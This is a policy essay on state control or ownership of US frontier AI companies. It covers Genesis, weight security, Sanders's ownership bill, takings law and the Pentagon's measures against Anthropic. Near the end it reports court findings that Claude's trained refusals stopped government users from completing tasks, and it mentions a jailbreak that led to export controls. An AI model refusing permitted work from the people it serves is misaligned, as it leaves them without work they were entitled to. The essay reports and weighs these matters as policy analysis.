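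By July 2026 more than 15 agencies had joined and federal commitments had passed $5 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*. The tasks include finding the causes of childhood cancers, managing the electricity grid and designing parts for nuclear weapons. The department counted 297 projects by the end of the first year, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The department's page on the mission now refers to harnessing "Super Intelligence", which makes Genesis sound like the programme Aschenbrenner had in mind.

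Genesis mostly uses AI to do science, whereas a national project would build the most advanced AI and control who else could build it. The order gives the energy secretary no power over what a frontier developer trains, releases or keeps on its servers, and it does not require the companies to protect their model weights. They take part as partners, and in December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations that were "interested in collaborating". Technology companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google later contributed tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*).

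The Genesis Mission also has much less funding than the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme had. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, calculated that each took about 0.4% of GDP at its peak, equivalent to roughly $80 billion a year when they wrote. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, ten times the federal commitments to Genesis announced in July. Even with this smaller budget, the mission's director, Darío Gil, has had to deny that his office is diverting research funds to it, Zhang (2026) reported in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

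Genesis could still make it easier for a president to start a national project later. It is building secure computing facilities and procedures for vetting outside researchers, and officials are getting used to working with the AI companies.

### Can rules make the companies secure?

The risk of theft is probably the strongest security argument for a state-run programme. RAND, a research organisation with long experience of defence work, grades AI security on five levels. A developer at the third level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and one at the fifth should withstand the most capable states. Belfield reported in September 2024 that no company had reached even the third. The following spring, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) called it almost certain that the Chinese Communist Party had penetrated every American frontier developer. Outsiders can hardly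 check that claim, and Belfield's assessment is more than two years old. Still, the technology has become more valuable since then, so foreign intelligence services have probably not lost interest.

RAND also found that stopping a determined state may be impossible without the government's help, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes, but such help falls far short of ownership. Belfield suggests that developers first report how they protect their weights, then meet binding standards that get stricter as their models become more capable, with intelligence agencies helping them reach the two highest levels. A government could refuse large quantities of advanced chips to a company that failed to meet the standards. Aschenbrenner's own requirements include extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in sealed government-standard rooms and armed protection for data centres. Defence contractors already accept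 versions of most of these, and Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance while remaining a private company.

An AI company makes money by running its models for millions of customers, so it has to keep copies of the weights on many machines connected to the outside world. A secret programme could keep a single copy in an isolated building. Regulation cannot easily close this gap. A regulator could order a company to isolate its most dangerous model in the same way, but the company would then have spent billions on a product it could not sell, and somebody would have to pay for the next one. This is a reason for the state to pay private companies to build such models, as it pays private shipyards to build submarines, but not much of a reason for it to own the companies.

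The state's own security is not obviously better. In *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that opposes Blackburn's draft, lists security failures at the Energy Department. The department suffered 159 successful cyber intrusions between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence got into its business networks in 2020, including those of the agency responsible for nuclear weapons. In July 2025 foreign hackers breached the Kansas City plant that makes about 80% of the non-nuclear parts of those weapons. The think tank concludes that handing model weights to the government would give thieves another place to look. These examples show that government control does not make a system secure by itself. The comparison with a purpose-built site is a little unfair, though, because officials keep the most closely guarded secrets on separate systems,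 and the examples do not show that spies reached those. Even *America's Superintelligence Project*, which treats the present situation as intolerable, warns that securing a national project "wouldn't be easy".

Strict vetting would also deprive the project of researchers. Frontier developers employ many people who are not American, and the June directive, which locked out Anthropic's foreign staff, gave some idea of the effect of requiring security clearances. The Manhattan Project relied on refugees and British scientists. One of the British delegation, Klaus Fuchs, was a Soviet spy, but the project would have been much weaker without the others.

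### Does the American lead call for a crash programme?

A crash programme can speed up only certain kinds of work. Levin and Maas give the example of the atomic bomb. If the United States had spent 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody knew which problems to give the engineers. By 1942, scientists had divided the task into parts that many teams could work on at once. Levin and Maas call this stage a "runway". In 2020 they doubted that AI had reached it, partly because no AI developer had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although technology companies could easily have afforded it.

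By that test, advanced AI is now within reach. But the same evidence weakens the case for a state programme, because private companies have brought the technology this far and are already spending at the rate of a wartime project. The physicists of 1942 needed the army to build uranium plants, whereas the government's main contribution in 2026 would be to combine the chips that the five largest companies now use separately and to stop them from duplicating research. That could produce a much larger training run than any company can manage alone, but it would also end the competition between them and perhaps drive away the investors who pay for the chips in the hope of selling products.

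The strength of the national security case for a state-run programme depends on the size of the American lead, which is difficult to measure. Public rankings in March 2026 put the best Chinese models only slightly behind, but they cover only released models, and American companies have held back some of their strongest. If the lead is comfortable, the United States does not need a crash programme to stay ahead. It could use some of that time for safety work, which Congress could require of private companies. Protecting the model weights would also matter a great deal, because a thief gains more when the lead is larger.

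A lead of only a few months makes the need for a national project look more urgent, but it also makes the project riskier. Aschenbrenner himself thinks it would take a couple of years to tighten security, prepare officials and turn rival companies into a working laboratory. Researchers would spend part of that time relocating, waiting for clearances and arguing about whose methods to use, while Chinese developers kept working. Stolen weights would also save those developers less time if their own models were nearly as good. A narrow lead therefore strengthens the case for a national project only if the government can build one unusually quickly or starts well before the danger is clear.

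Aschenbrenner argues that if a government project is inevitable, earlier is better. But much of the slow preparation he describes would be worth doing even if the project never happened. Staff with security clearances, hardened data centres and officials who understand the models would make private developers safer, and Congress could order that work now without deciding who should own the companies in 2028.

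## Would public ownership of AI companies serve the public better?

Some people would want the public to own AI companies even if the United States had no foreign rivals. They care about who gets the money that AI makes, whom the companies serve, and whether something so dangerous should be privately owned. A remedy for one of these concerns may do nothing about the others. For example, a fund that paid every American a dividend from AI profits would share the money, but it wouldn't stop a company from releasing an AI system recklessly.

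### Half of every company

The most detailed plan comes from Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that AI companies trained their models on other people's books, songs, journalism and code, mostly without permission or payment. The public should therefore share the wealth, he says, much as Alaskans receive a yearly payment from their state's oil. This is a reasonable argument for some public claim on the profits, but it only loosely supports his remedy. Only Americans would get the money, although people all over the world wrote the books, and a novelist whose work trained the models would receive the same amount as everyone else.

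The senator introduced his bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), on 18 June. It would tax any company with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue, payable in new shares, until the Treasury held half of every class of its shares. *An End to AI Competition?*, the American Action Forum's critique of the bill, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to issue another 100 and give them to the Treasury. Existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. Firms with other lines of business, such as Google, would have 90 days to split off their AI work.

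A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and place directors on each company's board. The president would choose the members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the House speaker, and no more than four could belong to one party. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the same protection that the atomic energy commissioners had in 1946. The commission's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Shareholders could not sue them for putting those goals ahead of profit.

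The Senate bill would give the government votes and board seats, but no separate power over model releases. With exactly half the votes, the commission could defeat a shareholder resolution but would need some private support to pass one. Managers normally decide when to release a model, and an evenly split board could not order them to ask permission first. The government would get a clear majority only in companies that underpaid the tax, which would owe enough extra shares to raise the public's holding to 60%.

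The bill also forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate how rival companies compete. If the commission wanted OpenAI and Anthropic both to hold back a dangerous kind of model for three months, either company could argue that this was illegal coordination. A regulator could impose the same delay on every company with one rule.

The promised payments look optimistic. A press release from Senator Sanders's office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, puts the first yearly payment at more than $1,000 a person, or 5% of the fund's value. The fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, and Sanders conceded that many AI firms were not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The fund would need $350 billion a year to pay out 5% of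 $7 trillion, and because it would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay about $700 billion in total dividends. The senator's office also says that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The Treasury would have paid nothing for its shares, but the public would still bear half of any fall in the companies' value, and its payments would shrink.

Roll Call considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The idea behind it has support in a less likely place.

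### A gift of 5%

In early June, President Trump told reporters that companies might give "pieces" of themselves to the public, making it their partner. He said he and Senator Sanders were not that far apart on economics. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a CNBC report that White House officials had by then been discussing the idea with Sam Altman for more than a year. OpenAI would donate shares to an investment fund, and households would receive some of the returns. The company had already proposed such a "public wealth fund" in a policy paper, though its version would also invest in businesses that use AI.

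In July, Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give the US government 5% of its shares, according to a Financial Times report cited in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House at that point, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). On 1 October, Trump was still undecided, telling Time magazine, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

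Vice President JD Vance gave a different reason for liking the idea. He worries that AI will make the rich much richer and cause political unrest, but he thinks cash payments leave poor people subservient to rich ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*, he prefers "pre-distribution", which would give ordinary people a seat at the bargaining table. That is an argument for votes or stronger unions, and a donated 5% would do little to provide either. Even if the shares carried votes, the foundation that controls OpenAI would still appoint its directors. A gift of this size would share profits, but it would bring no authority over releases and probably no board seat.

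The US government's stake in Intel did well as an investment but gave officials very little formal control. The government paid $8.9 billion for 10% of the company in August 2025, mostly with money that Intel was already due to receive in grants, and the shares were soon trading well above the price it had paid. But it got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The "golden share" that the government obtained in US Steel the same year brings no profits, but it lets the president veto certain decisions, including some plant closures. For anyone whose main worry is that an AI company will release a dangerous system, a single share with a veto over releases would be more useful than owning half the ordinary stock.

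### Confiscation or rescue

Spencer Ackerman, the journalist who called AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs, wants the government to take full ownership of AI companies. Some readers of his October column thought he was proposing a bailout, and one told him that France had paid huge sums when it nationalised industries in the 1980s. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) replied that the owners "should get nothing, and consider themselves lucky to get it". He regards the takeover as a matter of sovereignty and would use the Defense Production Act to force it through. The government would then hold every vote and board seat and decide on every release.

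Ackerman's argument for public ownership depends more on danger than the others do. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. If people who build a technology believe that about it, it is fair to ask why they should be allowed to own it. But changing the owner lowers the risk only if the new owner builds something different or builds more slowly. Ackerman also complains that a bill drafted by Anthropic would let regulators block a model only above a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. He takes this as permission to kill up to 50 people. A threshold for one kind of intervention does not permit everything below it, though he has a point that the companies should not choose the number.

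Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders would wait for the companies to fail before nationalizing them. Their *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026) argued that selling frontier models might never be a good business, because models are expensive to train and go out of date within months, and competitors give away similar ones. If investors gave up, the government would split each company in two. The research and product teams would become national laboratories under congressional oversight. Local or regional utilities would run the data centres and charge regulated prices, as many already do for water and electricity. The models would be open, carry no paid promotion and be trained only on properly licensed data.

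This plan would also give the state full control over releases, with Congress supervising. Its condition is far from being met, since investors valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion three months after the essay appeared. The argument also has an internal problem, because if free models are nearly as good as OpenAI's, the public can have good AI without owning the company, and if they are not, OpenAI has something valuable to sell. Schneier and Sanders could reply that many people rely on these products and that the teams behind them would be hard to reassemble. Those are good reasons to prevent a sudden collapse, but a temporary rescue might be enough.

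Britain carried out such a rescue in 1971, when the cost of developing a new jet engine bankrupted Rolls-Royce. The government nationalised the engine business, finished the engine, and sold the company to private investors in 1987. Rolls-Royce is still one of the world's leading makers of large jet engines. The American takeover of bankrupt railways in the north-east was slower and more expensive. The government spent roughly $7 billion on Conrail, the company it set up to run them from 1976, and sold it in 1987 for less than $2 billion.

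### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution constrains Ackerman's plan because it forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". The power to take property is called eminent domain. Governments mostly use it to buy land for roads from people who do not want to sell, but it also covers shares, patents and whole businesses. The government first needs legal authority for the taking, usually from Congress. The taking must serve a public purpose, which courts interpret broadly. The government must also pay the market price, meaning what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller. If the two sides disagree on the price, a court sets it.

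The government's duty to pay for what it takes applies even when a company has engaged in misconduct. Congress could fine or tax a developer. It could also ban a dangerous product, usually without owing compensation, but it would have to pay if it took over the same product and ran it. Confiscation without payment would therefore require a constitutional amendment or a radical change in the courts' position.

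Senator Sanders tries to avoid the problem by calling his levy a tax, since courts do not normally treat taxes as takings. Shareholders would probably cite a 2015 Supreme Court case about an old farm programme that made raisin growers hand part of their crop to the government, 47% of it in one year. The Court held that this was a taking that required payment. A levy of half a company's shares looks similar. But the growers were not paying a tax, and Congress has broad power to tax, so the bill's fate in court is hard to predict.

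Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, on 19 November 2026. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) put OpenAI's value at $850 billion in June, when its shares had no public market price. The federal government spent about $7 trillion in the 2025 financial year.

| Stake | Anthropic | OpenAI | Both | Both, as a share of annual federal spending |
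|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $88 billion | $43 billion | $130 billion | 2% |
| 50% | $875 billion | $425 billion | $1.3 trillion | 19% |
| 100% | $1.75 trillion | $850 billion | $2.6 trillion | 37% |

These sums change quickly. Fortune reported that by 4 December Anthropic's shares stood about 45% above their offer price, up from 17% on the first day, which implies a value of nearly $2.2 trillion. The cost of buying the whole company would have risen by about $400 billion in two weeks. The table also leaves out Google, Meta and xAI, three of the five companies with the most compute. A government that bought OpenAI and Anthropic would still face private competitors able to build frontier models.

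Buying AI companies differs from ordinary spending because the government gets an asset for its money. It could borrow the money to pay for them, and if the companies held their value, taxpayers would be no poorer on paper. But taxpayers would take over the risk from investors who chose it, at a price that already assumes enormous future profits.

The government would pay less for AI companies if it waited for them to fail. When it rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, it demanded almost 80% of the shares. A judge later found the demand illegal but awarded the shareholders nothing, because their shares would have been worthless without the rescue. An appeals court then threw out their claim altogether. Paying creditors is harder to avoid. The government took over the lines of Penn Central, the largest of the bankrupt railways, in 1976, and argued about their value for more than four years before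 settling for about $2.1 billion. A bankrupt AI company would also have long-term contracts for chips and electricity, which the government would have to honour, renegotiate or give up along with the computing power they provide.

### Would the researchers stay?

Even at full price, buying an AI company would not give the government what its researchers know. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier developer, gives the fullest account of this problem. It argues that frontier AI has no recipe, unlike steelmaking. Much of the work consists of judgement calls about experiments that succeed or fail for reasons nobody fully understands, and a handful of specialists can make the difference between a leading model and a mediocre one. These people can leave for competitors because California does not enforce agreements that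 would stop them. Many of the most valuable ones are already rich, so they are hard to keep with money. When the essay appeared, Meta had still not caught up with the leading labs despite its hiring spree.

The essay then describes a hypothetical in which the government forces Anthropic to remove a model's refusals. Employees stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves. Three or four important researchers leave within a month, probably starting with those who work on safety, since the order offends them most. The company reorganises to cover their work and falls behind, then loses customers and the confidence of investors. The government has to guarantee its debts and takes board seats in return, leaving officials in control of a company that no longer leads the field.

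This story is invented, and every step in it goes wrong for the government, but the first steps are believable given how OpenAI's staff reacted to Altman's dismissal. The order in which staff leave also matters for safety. If a takeover drove out the safety researchers first, the public could end up owning a more dangerous company than the one it bought.

Past nationalisations suggest that staff react more to what the new owner does than to the change of ownership itself. Venezuela nationalised its oil industry in 1976, paid the foreign companies, and kept most of the local managers and engineers, and the new state company, PDVSA, was well regarded for years. In 2002 and 2003 its staff joined a strike against President Hugo Chávez, who dismissed about 18,000 of them. Many went to work abroad, and output never fully recovered, although underinvestment also played a part. Rolls-Royce kept its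 engineers after it was nationalised in 1971, but few other firms built large jet engines, whereas an AI researcher who dislikes the new management can find another job within a week.

Schneier and Sanders accept that some employees would leave. They would bring pay into line with the civil service and let anyone dissatisfied work elsewhere, if the remaining private companies could still afford to pay more. This is consistent with the future they describe, where the AI boom has ended and few such jobs are left, but it would be reckless now. Nationalising all the frontier developers at once would remove the domestic competitors, but employees could still join foreign ones or start a company abroad.

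### When the regulator owns shares

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute rejects all of these plans, including the voluntary ones. He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation, and equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships "soft" nationalisation. He thinks both assume that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He argues that markets discover what works by letting companies try different ideas and customers choose among them. In his view, political judgement replaces that process once the government is a part-owner, because officials then have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. He also warns about the effect on free speech, and recommends broad taxes and general regulations as a better way to deal with AI's problems.

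The argument about discovery is persuasive for most of what people do with AI, because nobody in Washington could have listed the uses that customers have found for these models. The argument is weaker on catastrophic risk, because customers cannot reward a company for a disaster that did not happen, and experiments are a poor way to discover which releases are unsafe. Thierer's concern about speech is stronger than it may appear, since a government that owned the main chatbots could influence what millions of people read about it. American law offers some protection, because in 1995 the Supreme Court ruled that Amtrak, the passenger railway, had to respect the First Amendment since the government had created it and appointed most of its directors. The First Amendment does not bind private companies, but it would probably bind a fully nationalised AI company. It might not bind one in which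 the public held exactly half the shares.

Ownership also gives the government a reason to favour the companies it is supposed to restrain. Sanders and Schneier made this objection from the left in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* in June 2026, two months before they proposed nationalising companies that fail. They argue that a fund with a large holding in Nvidia would benefit if Nvidia sold more chips, so officials would be tempted to relax rules and hold back competitors. They suspect that AI billionaires are open to public stakes because they expect favourable policy to be worth more to them than the shares they give up. The American Action Forum, which dislikes government intervention far more than they do, makes a similar prediction. It expects companies to use the government's seat on their boards to lobby for barriers against new rivals, and suppliers to start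 competing on their connections with the White House.

Sanders and Schneier point to Norway, where they think dependence on oil companies has held back climate policy. Norway also depends on oil through taxes, which makes the example less useful. They propose taxing AI companies instead, for instance on the electricity that data centres use, but a government that relied on this revenue would have a similar interest in the industry's growth. A tax is still safer in that it puts no official on a company's board and gives the government no reason to prefer one company to another.

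The government's stake in General Motors from 2009 to 2013 shows how hard such conflicts are to prove. In 2010, when the Treasury owned most of the company, the federal road safety agency looked at reports of airbags failing in GM cars and decided not to open an investigation. GM later admitted that a faulty ignition switch was to blame, and a compensation fund linked the defect to 124 deaths. Nobody has shown that the Treasury's shares influenced the agency, which had made the same decision in 2007, when the government owned none. But when the government both owns and regulates a company, the public can't easily tell an honest mistake from a favour.

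Senator Sanders's bill would bar commissioners from owning shares in AI companies, and from working for one in the two years before they serve or the five years after. They would have to publish their votes every three months and could not use the fund to bail out a failing company. When reporters asked about control, the senator said the commission's decisions would be accountable to the public, "which we do not have right now". These rules are sensible protections against personal corruption, but they do less about the pressure that the payments would create. If every household received $1,000 a year from AI companies, a commissioner who delayed a profitable model on safety grounds would be reducing everyone's payment, and voters would complain to Congress.

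### Building a public model

Sanders and Schneier would prefer that governments build their own AI before any company fails. They call this an "AI Public Option", after the proposal for a public health insurer that would compete with private ones. Public institutions would develop and run the models, and private companies would have to offer something at least as good to win customers. Switzerland has already built a public model called Apertus. Researchers at Swiss universities and other public employees trained it on appropriately licensed data, using public supercomputers that run on renewable energy. Sanders and Schneier admit that its performance does not seriously compete with that of the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but they rate it far ahead on openness and respect for copyright.

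This approach avoids most of the difficulties of a takeover. The government would owe nobody compensation, and no existing team would have reason to quit. It would fully control its own model, including when to release it, but would have no votes, board seats or authority over releases at any private company.

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group, made a more ambitious version of the case in a paper on national security. The paper argues that a mission-driven public workforce would cost less, would help agencies judge what contractors sell them, and would let government scientists study dangerous behaviour in frontier models before company engineers with commercial motives did. Lockwood, who has worked on government supercomputers, wrote scathing notes on the paper. He thinks no staff in this field are affordable, and that a public programme that tried to match the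 largest AI companies would be hopelessly expensive. He also points out that the government's supercomputing centres succeed largely by working with private suppliers.

Lockwood is right about the cost of reaching the frontier. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 equals a quarter of the $200 billion that Congress provides for all research and development. But he may be too pessimistic about attracting staff. OpenAI recruited excellent researchers as a non-profit, before it could offer them much chance of getting rich. jhallard describes wealthy people who choose jobs by mission, which suggests that a good public laboratory could attract some of them. It would need interesting problems, enough compute, and pay above the usual civil service scale.

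A public model somewhat less capable than the best ones could still be very useful to a school or a court that wants to know what went into it. It might also push private companies to explain more about their own models. But it would do little to reduce the danger that worries Ackerman, because OpenAI and Anthropic would remain free to build and release whatever the law allowed.

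## What can a government do to AI companies without a new law?

By December 2026 Congress had passed no law that lets the US government license frontier models or take over the companies that make them. Officials had to use older statutes that Congress wrote to speed up arms production, keep saboteurs out of government computers and stop sensitive exports. They also made requests that companies were formally free to refuse. Useful questions in each case are who made the decision, whether they applied a published standard, what reasons they gave, and whether the company could appeal.

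### Five powers and their limits

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War. It lets the government make companies fill its orders first. jhallard recounts that presidents later used it to build up aluminium and titanium production, redirect medical supplies during Covid and develop sources of strategic minerals. Biden used it in 2023 to require developers to report on powerful models.

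The Act fits AI models badly. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. A developer could cite both exceptions if the government ordered a model without the usual restrictions. Some of a model's refusals also come from its training, so removing them means training a new version. jhallard points out that officials could not specify the result precisely. The Act also can't be used to take ownership, because Congress let its original power to requisition property lapse in 1953. Ackerman's plan to confiscate the AI companies under the Act would therefore need a new law.

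Two other statutes let officials exclude a supplier from government technology contracts if its products might expose government systems to sabotage. The government is acting as a customer here, so a company can lose a lot of business, but the exclusion doesn't stop it from selling to anyone else.

Export controls reach further, because the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company exports sensitive technology, and the law treats sharing that technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The June directive on Fable 5 could therefore cover Anthropic's own foreign staff. Congress also exempted most decisions under the 2018 export control law from the usual rules for challenging federal agencies in court, so companies can bring few claims other than constitutional ones. But the law gives the department no general power to stop Americans from using an American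 model.

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. This could cut a developer off from overseas investors or customers. The Act does not cover purely domestic business, and it exempts "informational materials", which helped TikTok defeat Trump's attempt to ban it in 2020. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act does not authorise tariffs, which suggests that the justices are reluctant to read large powers into its vaguer phrases.

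Finally, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government stop an inventor from publishing or patenting an invention that defence agencies think would be dangerous to reveal. The inventor can appeal to the commerce secretary and claim compensation. These orders depend on patent applications, so they have little effect on AI developers, who can protect model weights and training methods by keeping them secret.

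### Truman and the steel mills

None of these powers lets a president seize a company, and the Supreme Court has stopped a president who tried without a statute. In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea and a steel strike hours away, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman relied on his general powers as president and commander-in-chief. The companies' managers kept running the mills for the government while the owners sued.

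The Court ruled against him that June, by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president needed authority from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and had neither. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants during labour disputes and decided against it. The owners got their mills back, and the steelworkers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

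Judges now rely heavily on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in *Youngstown*. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against the will of Congress. A president who seized OpenAI without new legislation could argue that Congress has never rejected the idea for AI. The company would reply that Congress let the requisition power lapse in 1953, and that the Court struck down Truman's order even though the country was at war. The company would probably win. But *Youngstown* only protects owners from a president who acts alone, and Congress could authorise a takeover as long as the government paid for it.

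### The measures against Anthropic

At a meeting with Dario Amodei on 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without those limits. The threats were contradictory, because the designation treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the Act would have treated it as essential. Hegseth never used the Act against Anthropic, so no court has decided whether it would have worked.

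On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments that depended on it six months to stop. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that any company doing business with the military was barred from doing business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have prevented a firm that made army boots from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began cutting Anthropic off within days.

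The military's supply-chain statute requires the secretary to consult officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and tell Congress why. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth's announcement. Nothing in the record showed which less intrusive measures officials had considered. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

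Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, in letters signed the same day, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The military's statute, section 3252, covers sensitive defence systems and defines the risk as sabotage by an "adversary". The other, section 4713, applies across federal procurement and covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Challenges under section 4713 go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic took its other complaints to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

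On 26 March Judge Lin in San Francisco sided with Anthropic and blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. Her order, which the Department of Energy has posted, still allowed the Pentagon to change suppliers by lawful means. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. According to MLex (2026), the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the Pentagon's access to vital AI during a war.

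In its final ruling on 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair hearing. Judge Lin also held that section 3252 gave Hegseth no power to order a boycott. The government had first argued that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation, but later dropped that argument and said the company might supply a poisoned update. By the time of the ruling, it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model and argued only that it could not trust Anthropic.

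Anthropic lost on one claim. It had argued, relying on *Youngstown*, that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products, but Judge Lin held that the company had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. Deciding what federal offices buy is much closer to a president's ordinary job than running steel mills, which was the issue in *Youngstown*. Suppliers who lose government business over a dispute will therefore get more help from their rights to free speech and a fair hearing than from that case.

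A month later, the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, two to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks, and that a dispute over a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform. He found no retaliation, because the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Section 4713 lets an agency postpone notice to the supplier in an urgent case, and he thought Anthropic had received a fair chance to respond afterwards. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Whitford (2026) reported that she had called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

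The two rulings are less contradictory than they look, since "any person" covers a domestic company more easily than "adversary" does. But the judges also saw the facts differently. Katsas is right that a model can refuse an order even if its maker has no access to it after delivery. Judge Lin found, though, that one of the main examples of refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control, involved the ordinary commercial version, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. Unreliability is a good reason to choose another supplier, but calling the product a security threat on the same evidence seems to go too far, particularly when officials were discussing how to use the company's newer Mythos model.

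CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. This is a serious problem for AI companies because they all train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI may have more reason to worry than Anthropic because it kept control of the software that screens military requests.

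Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree because it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018. Meanwhile, the government had appealed Judge Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, according to Anthropic's own brief (2026). For now, the D.C. ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, but Judge Lin's ruling forbids the wider boycott and the president's ban.

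### Thirty days before anyone else

The White House was also working out how to see new models before their release. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed the signing, saying he disliked parts of the order. He had reportedly heard from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). The order he signed on 2 June was narrower. Its disclaimer covers "preclearance" as well as licensing, according to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. Daily, Halse and colleagues noted in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) that the White House denied conducting AI model oversight.

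As the law firm Pillsbury explains, the 30-day period comes before other trusted partners get a model. Many reports incorrectly described it as the period before public release. The public might therefore wait much longer than 30 days if a company gives a model first to the government, then to selected businesses and finally to everyone else. The order also provides for confidentiality and intellectual property safeguards, which companies would want before handing over an unreleased product.

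Ten days after the president disclaimed any power to approve releases in advance, his administration took Fable 5 off the market. The Commerce Department used export controls, as the voluntary scheme was not yet running and agencies had 60 days to design it. If developers learn to tell foreign users from American ones, a similar directive will still cut off foreign customers but no longer Americans.

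Officials had a reasonable case for acting quickly. A model that can help people break into computer systems may do a lot of damage in the weeks it takes to hold a hearing, and officials may have had evidence they could not publish. Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was limited and did not justify such broad restrictions. The Cairo Review considers whether officials had classified information about Chinese access to the model's capabilities, but doubts that this was the main reason for the restrictions.

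Most of what the public knows about how the restriction began and ended comes from Anthropic's notices to its customers. Because the Commerce Department withdrew the directive without a ruling, other developers have little guidance on what kind of jailbreak would lead to another one.

### Is the scheme still voluntary?

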